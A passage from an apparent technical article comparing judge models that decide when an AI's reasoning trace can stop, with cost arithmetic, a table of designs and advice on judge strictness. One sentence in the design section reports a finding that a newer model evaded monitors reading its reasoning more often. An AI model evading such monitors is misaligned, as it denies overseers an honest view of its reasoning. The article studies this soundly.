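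Written verdicts are much slower. If the judge writes 200 tokens of explanation at each check, 16 checks add 3,200 tokens and 64 seconds. The process then saves tokens over full reasoning only if the judge stops the trace by token 5,500. DTSR avoids this by requiring a number immediately.

Reading accounts for a larger share of the price than of these times. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) lists Astra's prices per million tokens as $8 for input, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output. An 8,000-token trace therefore costs 32 cents to write. Reading 68,000 tokens as new input costs 54 cents, so the checks would cost more than the reasoning. With a cache, the 8,000 new tokens cost 6.4 cents and the 60,000 repeated ones cost 2.4 cents, for a total of 8.8 cents.

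If the judge stops the trace halfway, at token 4,000, writing costs 16 cents. Without a cache, the judge has read 18,000 tokens by then for another 14.4 cents, and the total of 30.4 cents is hardly less than the 32 cents for the full trace. With a cache, the total is about 19.8 cents, 38% less than the full trace. Two systems could therefore stop at the same token with the same accuracy, and only the one with a cache would be worth running. Developers cannot normally interrupt a hosted model's trace, so these prices are only meant to compare reading with writing.

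A smaller judge reduces all of this overhead. Computation per token is roughly proportional to parameter count, so a 7-billion-parameter judge can read 68,000 tokens with about as much computation as a 32-billion-parameter model needs for 14,900. The evaluator behind /goal uses a small model for this reason, and Anthropic's documentation describes its cost as typically negligible compared with the main model's.

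### Choices in designing a judge

The systems described here make quite different choices, partly because they judge different things.

| System | Judge | What the judge sees | When it judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's harness | Claude | The running application and agreed criteria | After each feature, later after the whole build |
| Aletheia | Gemini | The proposed solution without its trace | After each attempt |
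| Claude Code's /goal | A small, fast model | The condition and the conversation | After each turn |
| DTSR | The generator's own weights | The question and the unfinished trace | At certain cues, at least 64 tokens apart |

Hiding the reasoning trace from the judge removes text that might persuade it to accept a mistake, but also removes evidence, such as a failed attempt that isn't mentioned in the final report. A judge that decides when the model should stop has no finished answer to read, so it has to use the unfinished trace, a trial answer or both. Traces may also become less informative. Mowshowitz reports OpenAI's finding that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

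Using the generator's own weights for the judge is simple and avoids keeping a second model in memory, although a fresh prompt still needs its own cache. A separate model can be smaller and use less compute, but it must be good at judging the task, which usually matters more than its model family.

Checks can be spaced further apart as the trace grows. If the judge reads the trace at 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, it reads only 15,500 tokens in total without a cache. But a trace that becomes sufficient just after token 4,000 will run to nearly twice the necessary length. A program could also use token confidence as a first filter and call the separate judge only when a trial answer passes. If that happened at tokens 4,000 and 6,000, the judge would read 10,000 tokens instead of 68,000. The filter would help less when the generator is confidently wrong, because the judge would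 have to reject the same answer repeatedly.

How strict a judge should be depends on how often it checks, because every check is another chance to stop too soon. A threshold that works well at one interval can be too lax at a shorter one. The right strictness also depends on what happens after a rejection. Aletheia admits failure after repeated rejections, which suits mathematicians who have little time to check wrong proofs. In early exit, a rejection makes the model reason longer, and a judge that never accepts adds its own computation to that of the full trace. Builders need to test for both wrong approvals and wrong rejections, since Rajasekaran's evaluator approved too much at first and the step-by-step proof checker rejected valid work.

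Some of the signals that need the least compute don't work for tasks without short answers. If a program takes 800 tokens to write, 16 trial versions would take 12,800, more than the trace itself. Two correct proofs or web pages may also have little text in common, so agreement between them is hard to measure. A judge can instead rate whether the reasoning is sufficient, as DTSR does, or check the work against criteria fixed in advance. In Anthropic's harness, for example, the generator proposes tests and the evaluator reviews them before the work begins. The criteria also shape the work. When Rajasekaran's prompt mentioned museum quality, the designs converged on a particular visual style.

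### When a cheap outside criterion is enough

An exact test is usually the best evaluator if one exists. Claude Code lets users replace the model's verdict with a script that runs after every turn, so that the agent continues until, for example, the program compiles and its tests pass. A script takes almost no compute, and the model's arguments cannot change its result. But it catches only the failures its tests cover, and it needs output it can run, so it can end an agent's work but can seldom stop a line of reasoning partway through.

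For mathematics problems with short answers, token confidence is a reasonable first choice if the developer can read the probabilities and tune the threshold on similar questions. Sixteen ten-token trial answers add only 160 tokens and use the generator's own cache. In Mo and colleagues' experiments, this kind of rule saved more than a quarter of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. A separate judge would have to improve on that by enough to justify the computation it uses to read the reasoning, and nobody has yet shown that it does when both methods are tuned with equal care.

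A plain token limit can be better still when many of the long traces end in wrong answers, as Dong and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro. It needs no second cache or trial answers, so it also suits a server that is short of memory, but the developer has to set it again for each new kind of task. When the generator does the work reliably and stops soon after finishing, even a good judge can save few tokens.
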